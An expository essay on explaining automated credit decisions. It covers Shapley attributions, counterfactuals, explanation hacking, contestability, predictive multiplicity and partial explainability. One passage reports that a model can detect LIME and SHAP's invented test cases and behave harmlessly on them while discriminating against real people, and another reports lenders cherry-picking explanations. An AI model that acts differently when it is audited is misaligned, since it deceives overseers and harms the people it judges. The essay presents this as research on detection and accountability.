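In the loan case, "a score of 400 or less and an income below 6,000 euros" guarantees a refusal. But if fewer than 5 per cent of the sampled people earn 6,000 euros or more, "a score of 400 or less" is precise enough by itself, because it holds for nearly everyone in the sample. The applicant would then receive a short rule that does not mention income, although a higher income would have got her the loan and might be the alternative that interests her most.

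### Dividing the difference among the inputs

A *feature attribution* divides a model's output among its inputs, showing how much each contributed compared with a reference case. The usual method uses the *Shapley value*, a way of sharing a joint cost among the people who incurred it, which comes from game theory. Engineers treat the inputs as the people and the output as the cost.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a version called Baseline Shapley. It starts with the reference case and replaces its values with the applicant's, one feature at a time, noting how much the output moves at each step. It does this for every possible order and averages the results. For a feature i among n features, the share is

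φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The shares always add up to the difference between the two outputs.

The reference is an approved applicant with a score of 560 and an income of 3,000 euros, who has 560 + 120 = 680 points. Replacing the score first lowers the total by 160, to 520, and replacing the income then lowers it by 8, to 512. Replacing the income first gives the same shares because the bank simply adds the points.

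The order in which features are changed matters when they interact. Suppose the bank gave no points for income to anyone with a score below 500. The loan applicant would have 400 points, 280 fewer than the reference applicant. If the score changes first, it accounts for all 280 points. If income changes first, it accounts for 8 points and the score for 272. Averaged over the two orders, the score accounts for 276 points and income for 4.

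Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), made Shapley values popular under the name SHAP. They proved that only one way of dividing an output satisfies three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the shares add up. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem takes v as given, and that different choices of v lead to different shares. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that SHAP gives the one right answer.

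Sundararajan and Najmi found that these differences can be large. In one common version, v(S) is the model's average output for people who share the applicant's values on the features in S. They trained a model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten features in the data, and this version also gave credit to the other seven. This can happen when unused features are correlated with the ones the model uses. A bank could therefore find age among the reasons for a refusal even though its model did not use age. Baseline Shapley always gives unused features a share of zero, but somebody has to choose the reference case.

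### Two correct reasons for one refusal

The choice of reference can change the main reason for a refusal. Suppose the bank compares the loan applicant with someone who also has a score of 400 but earns 6,000 euros and just qualifies.

| Reference applicant | Reference total | Loan applicant's shortfall | Due to the agency's score | Due to income |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score of 560, income of 3,000 euros | 680 | 168 | 160 | 8 |
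| Score of 400, income of 6,000 euros | 640 | 128 | 0 | 128 |

The applicant, model and method are the same in both comparisons, but her score accounts for 160 of the 168 missing points in one, and her income accounts for all 128 in the other. Each answer correctly explains why the bank treated her differently from another person, but that person is different in each comparison. Whoever chooses the comparison therefore decides the "reason" for the refusal.

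The bank could instead average over many approved applicants. If half of them resembled one of these two and half resembled the other, her score would account for 80 points and her income for 68. Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient individual, but the bank still has to choose the group. US credit rules, for example, let lenders compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who just passed.

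*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices. The procedure groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile using Baseline Shapley, and reports the factors with the largest shares. If a lender applied it to the loan case above, the applicant's notice would begin with either her credit score or her income, depending on which reference the lender used.

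Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation can help to settle such choices. US refusal notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help consumers learn where they fell short. For the second purpose, a reference applicant whom the recipient could realistically come to resemble seems better. That favours the one who earns 3,000 euros, at least if the loan applicant can improve her credit record more easily than double her pay.

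### What the advice assumes

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that explanations which select a few features for a person's attention are useful only under assumptions that people easily overlook.

One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that a person can change one feature while the others stay the same. But someone who takes a better-paid job raises her income and loses her length of service with her employer, which a lender may also count. Someone who waits for a raise gains on both. The statement that the loan applicant needs 6,000 euros a month has the same problem, because it covers only the bank's stage and treats the agency's score of 400 as fixed. If she takes two years to find better-paid work and misses no payments, her score rises by 120 points and she needs only 3,000 euros.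 If she applies for credit elsewhere in the meantime, she loses 20 points for each application that still counts as recent.

Another assumption is that a change is equally hard for everyone. The distance measures described above treat changes as equal if they are equally large relative to the spread of the data. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make 5,000 dollars of income equivalent to a year in a job, and another whose data make the figure 10,000 dollars. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular person. A raise may be easy for someone with a rare skill and out of reach for someone caring for a parent. To tailor its advice, the lender would have to learn about each applicant's health, family and plans, and Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in invading people's privacy to respect their autonomy.

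The advice also assumes that the model will stay the same. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so an applicant who spends two years following the advice may find that the rule has changed. The advice can itself cause the change. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that when many applicants follow the advice, the data change, and a model refitted to the new data may refuse them. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a lender would have to approve anyone who made the stated changes, even if it had since replaced the model. This would protect applicants, but it would also require lenders to approve loans that their newer models predict will fail.

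Barocas and colleagues add that a higher value on a given factor is not always better. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant told that her time in the job was too short could wait too long before reapplying. And a refused applicant who learns how to qualify for a loan may not realise that the advice is for a loan at a high interest rate, and that a cheaper one would require different changes.

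Offering several counterfactuals would solve some of these problems, because the applicant could choose the one that suited her. But each additional counterfactual reveals more of a model that the lender may want to keep secret.

### Picking the explanation that suits the decision maker

When a decision has many true explanations, the decision maker can give the one that serves its own interests. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, in *Explanation Hacking* (2024), argue that the trend towards giving people feasible advice can lead to this "explanation hacking", and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. The name recalls p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many statistical analyses and reports the one that gives the desired result.

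In the loan case, a bank that wanted to avoid questions about the credit agency could compare every refused applicant with a high earner. Its letters would then be about income, and an applicant with a stranger's missed payment in her file would have no reason to check it. A bank that wanted to avoid complaints about how it treats people on low incomes could instead compare applicants with the reference applicant who has a score of 560, and neither bank would have to lie. Barocas and colleagues mention a lender that explains how to qualify for whichever interest rate earns it the most.

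In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to detect cherry-picking. They call a counterfactual cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the provider's own standard. In their example, a lender says it prefers explanations with the fewest changes. It tells Alice that she needed more income and two more years of work, but not that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man.

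The experiments used a standard set of census records and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. In one scenario, the provider secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming only to minimise the number of changes. An auditor with the full code would have found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, but in 8 of the first 100 the provider had passed over a better explanation.

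The auditor's task is harder without the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run avoided the sensitive features and the other did not. In 25 pairs, the explanations from the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so they looked better by the stated standard than those from the honest, unrestricted run. This happened because the version of DiCE they used changes features at random and stops at the first counterfactual it finds, which is often not the best. A more thorough search would probably leave less room for manipulation. Even then, an auditor who reproduced every published explanation could not know what else the provider had tried and discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance instead of trying to detect manipulation afterwards.

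A dishonest company can also build a model so that the explanation method gives misleading results. LIME and some versions of SHAP test a model on invented cases, which often look unlike any real person. Hinns and colleagues note that a model can therefore discriminate against real people while its LIME and SHAP explanations appear unbiased. It only has to detect the invented cases and apply a harmless rule to them.

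*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that explanation methods applied to a finished model cannot certify that its process is fair. This is convincing where an auditor can only submit cases and read the results. An auditor who can also inspect the code and training data has other ways to look for a concealed rule. The finding still means that a company's own LIME or SHAP report is weak evidence of fairness.

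### How often explanations disagree

Honest companies also face conflicting explanations from different methods. *XALIGN* (2026) compares versions of SHAP with LIME on German credit data. The methods agreed on the importance of several features, including the loan's length and size and the state of the borrower's checking account. *XALIGN* suggests that disagreement is more likely where features interact, data are scarce or the model's output changes abruptly.

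Changing the model can affect an explanation as much as changing the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that make equivalent predictions. Such models can still give different attributions, mainly because they belong to different families, such as linear formulas and sets of decision trees. The difference remained when the models were trained on the same data.

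The explanations may all be correct, since two models can reach the same result in different ways. But when a bank chooses between two equally accurate models, it also chooses which reasons it will give its customers. Someone who expects an explanation to show why a borrower is risky may learn only how one of several equally accurate models works.

Tests of which explanation is more faithful can give conflicting results, so they don't always settle disagreements between explanations. A *comprehensiveness* test removes the features that the explanation names and checks whether the output changes. A *sufficiency* test keeps only those features and checks whether the output stays the same. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has been bankrupt or owes tax, and both are true of an applicant. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy passes the sufficiency test, because bankruptcy alone leads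 to refusal, but it fails the comprehensiveness test, because the bank would still refuse her for owing tax.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third that checks how well an attribution predicts changes in the output, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the tests check different claims about the model. "This was enough for a refusal" can be true while "without this you would have been approved" is false, and vice versa. A company that calls its explanations faithful should therefore say which claim it has tested.

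### Rating the methods against the AI Act

Companies in the EU still have to choose an explanation method. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and whether an explanation names only features that influenced the output. The researchers asked ChatGPT for draft ratings, then changed every rating after reviewing the literature. They combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each legal provision, giving the most weight to mandatory properties.

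For the right to explanation in Article 86, SHAP scored highest at 0.80, followed by Anchors at 0.68. LIME received no rating above 3. It received only 1 for stability because its random variants can produce a different explanation on each run. Anchors and DiCE also received 1 for stability. The ranking did not change when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2.

They say that the scores do not prove compliance, and there are other reasons for caution. Their check varied the legal weights but not the ratings, which are more subjective. SHAP received the top rating for naming only features that influence the output, but Sundararajan and Najmi showed that a common version gives credit to features the model does not use. The ratings also do not specify which reference case a company should choose. A bank could use the highest-rated method, compare the loan applicant with someone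 who earns 6,000 euros, and send her an explanation that attributes none of the decision to her credit score.

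## What information lets a person challenge a decision?

The loan applicant has a strong case for getting the refusal reversed if the missed payment in her file belongs to someone else with the same name, but she will not learn this from a letter that mentions only her income. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence could show that an automated decision is wrong. They conclude that the usual technical explanations are not enough and describe three kinds of evidence that can be enough.

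### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it cannot observe repayment in advance. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore use two standards:

- A decision *misjudges the person* if it does not match what she would actually do, for example if the bank refuses someone who would have repaid. They call such a decision "normatively contestable".
- A decision *misjudges what the data warrant* if it differs from the one the bank would reach with her true data and the true chance of repayment for people with those data. They call such a decision "epistemically contestable".

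In symbols, the decision that the data warrant is

d(x) = approve if P(repayment | x) > τ, and refuse otherwise,

where x stands for the person's true features and τ is a threshold that reflects how much risk the bank accepts. The actual decision can differ from d(x) because the model estimates the probability badly or because the features on file are wrong.

Suppose the bank requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment, and 70 of every 100 people with an applicant's features repay. The data justify refusing her, but the bank misjudges her if she is one of the 70 who would repay. If 90 of every 100 actually repaid and a faulty model put the figure at 60, refusing her would go against the data, even if she were one of the ten who would default.

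Both standards test a decision against the bank's own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues chose them because they expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation, and a bank that remains committed to its principles should correct a decision that violates them. They leave aside complaints about the principles themselves. This restriction matters because, as they acknowledge, a model that uses sex or ethnicity may predict repayment well and still discriminate.

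### Why an odd explanation proves little

Many researchers expect people to contest decisions by comparing an explanation with common sense, but this comparison may not show which decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple tests, on German credit records. It rejected an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 marks more should help, so something has probably gone wrong. However, the mistake could be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

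In an artificial example, each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repayment. The bank wants to approve anyone whose chance is above 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

| | x | True chance | Model's estimate | What the data warrant | Model's decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refusal | Refusal |
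| Similar person | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refusal | Approval |

The applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that the model would have approved her at 0.26. She objects, rightly, that people so alike should get the same decision. But the data justify refusing both, so the error is approving the person at 0.26, and her own refusal should stand. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when a sound intuition conflicts with an explanation in this way, at least one decision near the person's case must be wrong, though not necessarily the person's own.

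A conflict between the facts and an explanation from LIME, the local linear method, can prove even less. Around x = 0.6, the model's estimate of the chance of repayment falls as x rises, so LIME gives x a negative weight, although the true chance rises. For a person at x = 0.6, the model estimates a chance of 0.8 when the true chance is 0.6. It still correctly approves her, and it decides correctly for everyone whose x is within 0.1 of hers.

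Freiesleben and colleagues say the same about anchors, which are if-then rules whose conditions are sufficient for a result, but their argument is weaker here. They consider someone who believes that certain facts are sufficient for one decision and finds that, in the model, other facts are sufficient for the opposite one. In their counterexample, the person does not meet the conditions of the rule she appeals to. If a sound rule made certain facts sufficient for approval, and they were true of a refused applicant, the refusal would be wrong, and she could show this without an anchor. But such a rule is hard to find. For example, a very high salary is not sufficient if the applicant also has large debts.

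Other intuitions about when a decision is wrong are also unreliable. A lender may rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a higher income doesn't always make someone a safer borrower, because very high incomes sometimes go with irregular earnings. Most models make some errors, so a person who finds one in a case similar to hers learns little about whether the decision about her was wrong.

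### Wrong data

Evidence about the input data can show that a particular decision is wrong. Suppose a loan applicant's file includes a missed payment from 12 months ago, but it was her namesake who missed that payment, and her own last missed payment was 60 months ago.

| | Agency's file | True record |
|---|---:|---:|
| Months since last missed payment | 12 | 60 |
| Recent credit applications | 3 | 3 |
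| Agency's score | 400 | 640 |
| Points for income | 112 | 112 |
| Total (640 needed) | 512 | 752 |
| Decision | Refusal | Approval |

To make this case, she needs to know which data the agency and the bank used, and what they would have decided with the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people both. For the second, they propose "what-if" access, which lets a person run the model on a limited set of alternative inputs. This access is useful because many errors don't affect the decision. If her own last missed payment had been 30 months ago, correcting the error would raise her total only to 602, and the bank would still refuse her.

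The argument's premise is that the model gives the right decision when it has the right data. A bank could deny this only by casting doubt on the model it uses for everyone else, so this kind of challenge is very hard to resist. The applicant still has to prove that the payment was not hers.

### Equally good models that disagree

When engineers train a model, they choose its type for good reasons, but they set other things, such as random seeds, by convention or arbitrarily. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*.

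Suppose the agency and the bank could have used any of 100 equally good models, of which 30 would approve a certain applicant and 70 would refuse her. Her data warrant either approval or refusal. If they warrant approval, 70 models are wrong about her, and if they warrant refusal, 30 are. Either way, at least 30 of the 100 are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues state the general result as a lower bound:

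P(a randomly drawn model is wrong about her) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse).

The 30 per cent bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what that model decides. It does not show that her refusal had at least a 30 per cent chance of being a mistake. Once the bank has refused her, the refusal is wrong only if her data warrant approval, and how likely that is cannot be judged by counting the models. The bound also assumes that her data are correct. If all 100 models used the namesake's missed payment, they might all refuse her, and the bound would then be zero.

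Freiesleben and colleagues count such disagreement between models as evidence that can justify reversing a decision. If the models split evenly, it would be hard for the bank to present its refusal as more than luck. A 70 to 30 split in favor of refusal seems a better reason to review the case than to grant the loan, since a bank that followed the majority would still refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the decision maker should draw the models at random from those its procedure could have produced, without regard to the person's data. Otherwise it could pick models that give the same result as its original decision.

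Disagreement between models matters less if the people who use the scores largely ignore them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions that randomly assigned which model's score reviewers saw for each applicant. The models disagreed substantially about individuals, but the researchers found little evidence that the choice of score changed admission decisions. A rejected applicant there who proved that another model would have scored her higher would still not have shown that the higher score would have helped her.

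### Facts the system never considered

A decision can be right on the data a system uses and still leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and the version history of her essay. They call such facts *overruling evidence* if considering them would change the decision. The loan applicant might show that her savings, which the bank's rule ignores, are larger than the loan.

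Since nobody can observe in advance whether she will repay, this is often the closest she can get to showing that the bank has misjudged her as a person. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, according to which people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also offer a proof that a decision maker with the best possible model makes no more mistakes on average when it considers more features. As it stands, the proof works for a bank that sets its threshold at a 50 per cent chance of repayment. A bank with a higher threshold treats a bad loan as worse than a wrong refusal. For that bank, more evidence never raises the expected cost of mistakes, but it can raise their number.

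The bank has no model of how savings affect repayment, so the applicant has to argue that their savings make enough of a difference, and the outcome depends on negotiation. Applicants are also likely to mention their savings but not money they owe to relatives, so the bank has good reason to ask questions before giving the new facts full weight. Freiesleben and colleagues think the bank should be most willing to listen when its model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person. *Contestability on the Margins*, which concerns public services, suggests designing algorithms to request more information when a case is too close to the decision threshold.

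Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to contest a decision would mean little without these kinds of evidence. The CJEU's 2025 judgment supports people's access to their own data more clearly than a duty to train rival models.

### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal?

Huang and Grote set a lower bar. They consider a decision contestable if the person has information she can use as a basis for demanding that the decision maker revoke it. They adopt a *triggering standard* for this information, which it meets if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that a review should follow. The stricter *overturn standard*, which they don't adopt, would require enough information to reverse the decision.

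It seems right that someone who cannot inspect the model or train others to compare with it should only have to raise a doubt, because a reviewer can then do those things. The borrower who should have asked for 38 marks more has not shown that the refusal was wrong, but a lender that heard about the case would be careless not to look into it. The same goes for a split of 70 to 30 among equally good models. But if any oddity in a model were enough, nearly everyone could demand a review.

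### Which errors counterfactuals expose

Huang and Grote ask whether a counterfactual explanation would reveal each of three sources of error. It is best at revealing discrimination. If Kenji learns that an employer's program would have selected him had he been white and otherwise the same, he has grounds for a challenge, even if one more year of experience would also have been enough and counts as the smaller change. Huang and Grote let him rely on either fact, because any measure of which change is smaller is open to dispute.

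The right counterfactual may be hard to find, though. A program that rejects a non-white woman might also reject a white woman or a non-white man with the same record, but accept a white man with that record. Checking each feature separately would miss this. With n forbidden features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, or 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

Some counterfactuals also need other facts to support a challenge. Even if Kyle Behm had learned that a better personality test result would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered his result but did not affect his work. Another candidate with the same result might not have been able to show this.

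Counterfactuals are less useful when a generally sound pattern does not fit the person, as with Yaojun, the vegan with thalassaemia. To know to show him the counterfactual about his diet, the hospital would have to know where its model goes wrong, and then it could have tried to fix the model.

Counterfactuals are least suited to revealing errors in the data. Wachter and colleagues recommended them partly for this purpose, since someone who hears that a low income led to a refusal can object that the income on file is wrong. Huang and Grote reply with an example in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because an out-of-date record shows that her debts are too high for her income. If the bank told her what ratio of debt to income would have been low enough, she would notice that hers is already that low. But many other counterfactuals are true of her case, and nothing ensures that she receives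 this one. They conclude that it would be easier and safer to ask her to check the record.

They also point out that counterfactuals useful for contesting a decision tend to differ from those useful for recourse. Useful advice concerns things a person can change, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns race, sex or age. The difference is smaller for errors in the data, because the same statement about the last missed payment can show one applicant how long to wait and another that her file is wrong.

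### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose that people choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number on the model, because a decision maker cannot easily tell which ones a person needs. Behm could have asked about a better test result, and then about a different race. The loan applicant could ask what the bank would have decided if her last missed payment had been 60 months ago. Decision makers would find it harder to avoid scrutiny by offering a convenient explanation, and people could use what only they know about themselves to choose what to ask.

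The number of queries has to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. When the formulas are as simple as those in the loan case, even three queries could reveal them completely if the bank answered each one with a total. If it answered only "approve" or "refuse", the applicant would learn much less about the formulas but could still find out that 60 months would have changed the decision.

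People who can make only a few queries must decide whether to test their strongest suspicion first or spread the queries over different possibilities. Many will not know what to suspect. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with unexplained headaches who cannot tell which of her habits might be relevant until a doctor asks the right questions. Huang and Grote therefore adopt Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers, who would know the law, the subject and earlier disputes.

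*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* provides some support for this. Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. The interviewees wanted help making sense of decisions, support in contesting them, and a proper allocation of responsibility.

### What experiments have found

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested how well 316 people understood explanations of a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit limit. Most participants knew little about AI. Some participants saw a chart of feature attributions, and others saw curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied.

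Each participant then answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Before the test, some participants had practised with a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation could not show. Others had used a version that also gave them a different explanation that answered their question. Nobody could use a chatbot during the test.

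| Correct answers | Explanation alone | Chatbot that pointed out limits | Chatbot that also gave another explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attribution chart: what it shows | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attribution chart: what it cannot show | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves: what they cannot show | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who had only the chart could usually read it, but about seven times in ten they drew a conclusion that it did not support. Those who had used a chatbot did better both on the questions that the chart could answer and on those it could not, so learning to answer "cannot tell" more often is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

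Xuan and colleagues had earlier interviewed nine people. One of them reasoned that if certain features had lowered a score, their values must be too low. A loan applicant who thought this way about the 60 points she lost for credit applications would apply for more credit and lose 20 points each time. Showing the interviewees several explanations together did not reliably correct such mistakes, and some took a second explanation as confirming their misreading of the first. Under Huang and Grote's proposal, people who put more queries to a model may therefore also misread more answers, which strengthens the case for giving them a case worker as well.

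Counterfactual explanations may also be harder to understand than their supporters assume. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who worked on loan cases with an AI assistant understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones (z = −3.02, p = 0.015). Most of the experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study based on an invented bank case, found the explanations neither helpful for understanding the decision nor suitable for judging whether it was lawful. Neither group was in the position of an applicant whom a bank had refused.

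Explanations seem to make decisions look fairer. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about a loan scenario. People thought the lender informed applicants more fairly when it gave explanations, and they thought the procedure was fairer when applicants could contest the decision. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

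It is less clear why people value being able to contest a decision. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) describe two possible reasons: it corrects errors, and it respects a person's dignity. If people valued it only for correcting errors, they should value an appeal more in a system that makes more errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this with 1,919 US job seekers in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* Each person made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems whose features the researchers varied at random.

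| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the probability of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 |
| A rejected applicant can have a human review the case | 15.6 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

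The value of an appeal hardly depended on the error rate. When the rate of wrongful rejections went from 10 to 30 per cent, the value probably changed by less than 3 percentage points. This suggests that people want appeals for reasons beyond correcting errors. Wang and colleagues note that participants may instead have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made many mistakes. Unlike real appeals, those in the experiment took no time or effort.

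None of these experiments gave people a wrong decision and counted how many got it reversed. Researchers could do this by adding a missed payment by someone with the same name to some applicants' files. One group would get a counterfactual explanation, another would see the file itself, and a third could query the model a few times. If Huang and Grote are right about data errors, the group with the file should find the most errors.

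## Can a decision be explained when only some of its stages can be?

Showing people their files or letting them query a model helps only with the stages that somebody can open to them. Suppose the credit agency in the loan case replaces its formula with a neural network, which gives the applicant the same score of 400. The bank can still say exactly what it did with the score, but nobody can say how her payment record led to it. This is *partial explainability*, where people can explain some stages of a process but not others, or not the whole.

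*Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) uses the phrase differently, for methods that give an approximate account of a complex model, for example by building a simpler model that imitates it. Such an account may be slightly wrong throughout. The bank's account of its own stage is exact, but it leaves out the agency's stage.

### How a process can be partly explainable

Often an opaque stage feeds a clear rule, as when the agency's network produces the 400 and the bank adds 112 points for income. The applicant can check the bank's sum, but she doesn't know where the 400 came from, so the explanation "Your score was too low" is opaque to her. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes the general point that explanations in terms of a model's inputs will be opaque to people who don't understand those inputs.

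A clear stage can also feed an opaque one. The bank might calculate the total of 512 from published formulas and then pass it, with the rest of the file, to a loan officer who decides without recording her reasons. The applicant could verify every point and still not know whether the points affected the decision. It is possible that they did not. In the field experiment on college admissions, researchers found little evidence that the score shown to reviewers changed their decisions.

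A third possibility is an opaque screen before a clear decision. Suppose a fraud-detection network discards some applications before the bank counts points. The bank can fully explain what happens to the rest, but its points rule can't explain why the others were discarded, because it was never applied to them.

Finally, every stage may be clear while the people involved misunderstand how the stages combine. Adding one rule to the loan case shows this.

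### A true statement about the wrong stage

Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose agency score is under 450, before it counts any points. The agency is using its original formula again, so all three rules are simple. An adviser who knows only the points stage tells the applicant that with 6,000 euros a month she would reach 640. That is correct for the points stage, where 400 + 240 = 640, but the bank would refuse her before that stage whatever she earns, because her agency score of 400 is under 450.

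| What changes | Agency's score | Total | Points stage alone | Whole process |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 512 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Income rises to 6,000 euros | 400 | 640 | Approval | Refusal |
| 10 more months without a missed payment | 450 | 562 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 10 more months, and income rises to 4,750 euros | 450 | 640 | Approval | Approval |
| 26 more months without a missed payment | 530 | 642 | Approval | Approval |

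The adviser's mistake most harms people who could act on the advice. Scores under this formula are multiples of 5, so the highest failing score is 445, and someone with that score needs 4,875 euros a month to reach 640. The screen therefore changes the result only for people who earn at least that much. An applicant who found a job at 6,000 euros next month and reapplied would get another refusal.

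The statement "You had 512 points and needed 640" is also wrong now, because the bank never counted her points. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure the organisation actually applied, and this statement would describe a different one. But a letter that mentioned only the screen would mislead her too. She might wait 10 months, reach a score of 450 and still be 78 points short at the next stage. She needs to know that there are two tests, what they are, and that she has to pass both.

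### Why explaining the parts is not enough

*AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) summarises Zachary Lipton's 2018 taxonomy of interpretability, which includes decomposability and simulatability. A model is decomposable if each of its parts, including its inputs and calculations, has an intuitive explanation. It is simulatable if a person can follow every step from the input to the decision. Because decomposability concerns each part separately, it doesn't guarantee that anyone knows what the parts do together.

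Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) build this point into a test in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*. They represent a model as a graph, in which the nodes are operations and the arrows show where data go. Someone who wants to show that the model is explainable then has to:

1. divide the graph into parts and state, for each part, what it does;
2. give evidence for each statement, such as a mathematical derivation or an experiment that removes the part;
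3. state how the parts combine, again with evidence, until the statements cover everything from the inputs to the output.

If the statements account for every part, the explanation has *structural coverage*. If they account for every combination, it has *compositional coverage*. Merry and colleagues require both, because "composition itself requires explanation". In their example, one part of a medical model computes a risk from age and another from blood pressure. If the parts give 3 and 4, the result could be 7 or 12, depending on whether the model adds or multiplies them. It could be something else if blood pressure counts for more in older people.

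In the loan case, the agency's formula, the screen and the points rule provide structural coverage. Compositional coverage also requires stating that the bank counts points only for scores of at least 450.

Sometimes describing how the parts of a decision combine doesn't help explain it. Merry and colleagues consider a formula that adds up 10,000 weighted features. Anyone can explain a single weight, and "all 10,000 contributions add up" correctly describes the combination, but most people would learn almost nothing from it. Grouping the features, for instance into demographic facts and laboratory results, might help, but only if meaningful groups exist. This is a good reason to doubt the common claim that simple types of formula are always explainable.

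Merry and colleagues' case against dense neural networks is less convincing. They conclude that finding the meaningful parts of such a network is intractable because there are so many sets of connections to consider. Even a small network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and so 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, sets that might form a meaningful part. But a good search method need not try them all, so the number of sets does not show that the search must fail. Merry and colleagues do say that their test is sufficient but not necessary for explainability, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way.

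To show that a real model can pass the test, they explained PREDICT, which estimates the five-year risk of heart disease and stroke and is used in about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. They described the role of each of its 12 predictors, combined these into four groups such as demographics and treatments, and explained how the groups produce the final risk. They wrote for researchers who know predictive models, so a patient would need a different version. They also point out that a model can pass the test and still be wrong about the world.

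Merry and colleagues warn against reporting what percentage of a model someone has explained, because it is hard to know in advance which part matters most. A bank could explain the agency's formula and the points rule, keep secret the screen that led it to refuse the applicant, and still say that it had explained two of its three stages.

### Models that decide from named concepts

Some engineers design systems to be partly explainable. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) popularised one such design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A first stage, g, turns the input x into estimates of concepts that people have named, and a second stage, f, makes the prediction from those estimates alone, so the output is f(g(x)). For knee X-rays, g estimated ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f predicted the severity of arthritis.

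The first stage is usually a deep network and remains opaque. But a radiologist who sees that the model has labelled a flaw in the image as a bone spur can correct that concept and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections improved accuracy substantially, and that the design itself reduced accuracy only a little, if at all. On X-rays, the best bottleneck models had slightly smaller errors than an ordinary network. On photographs of birds, the best one misidentified 20 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

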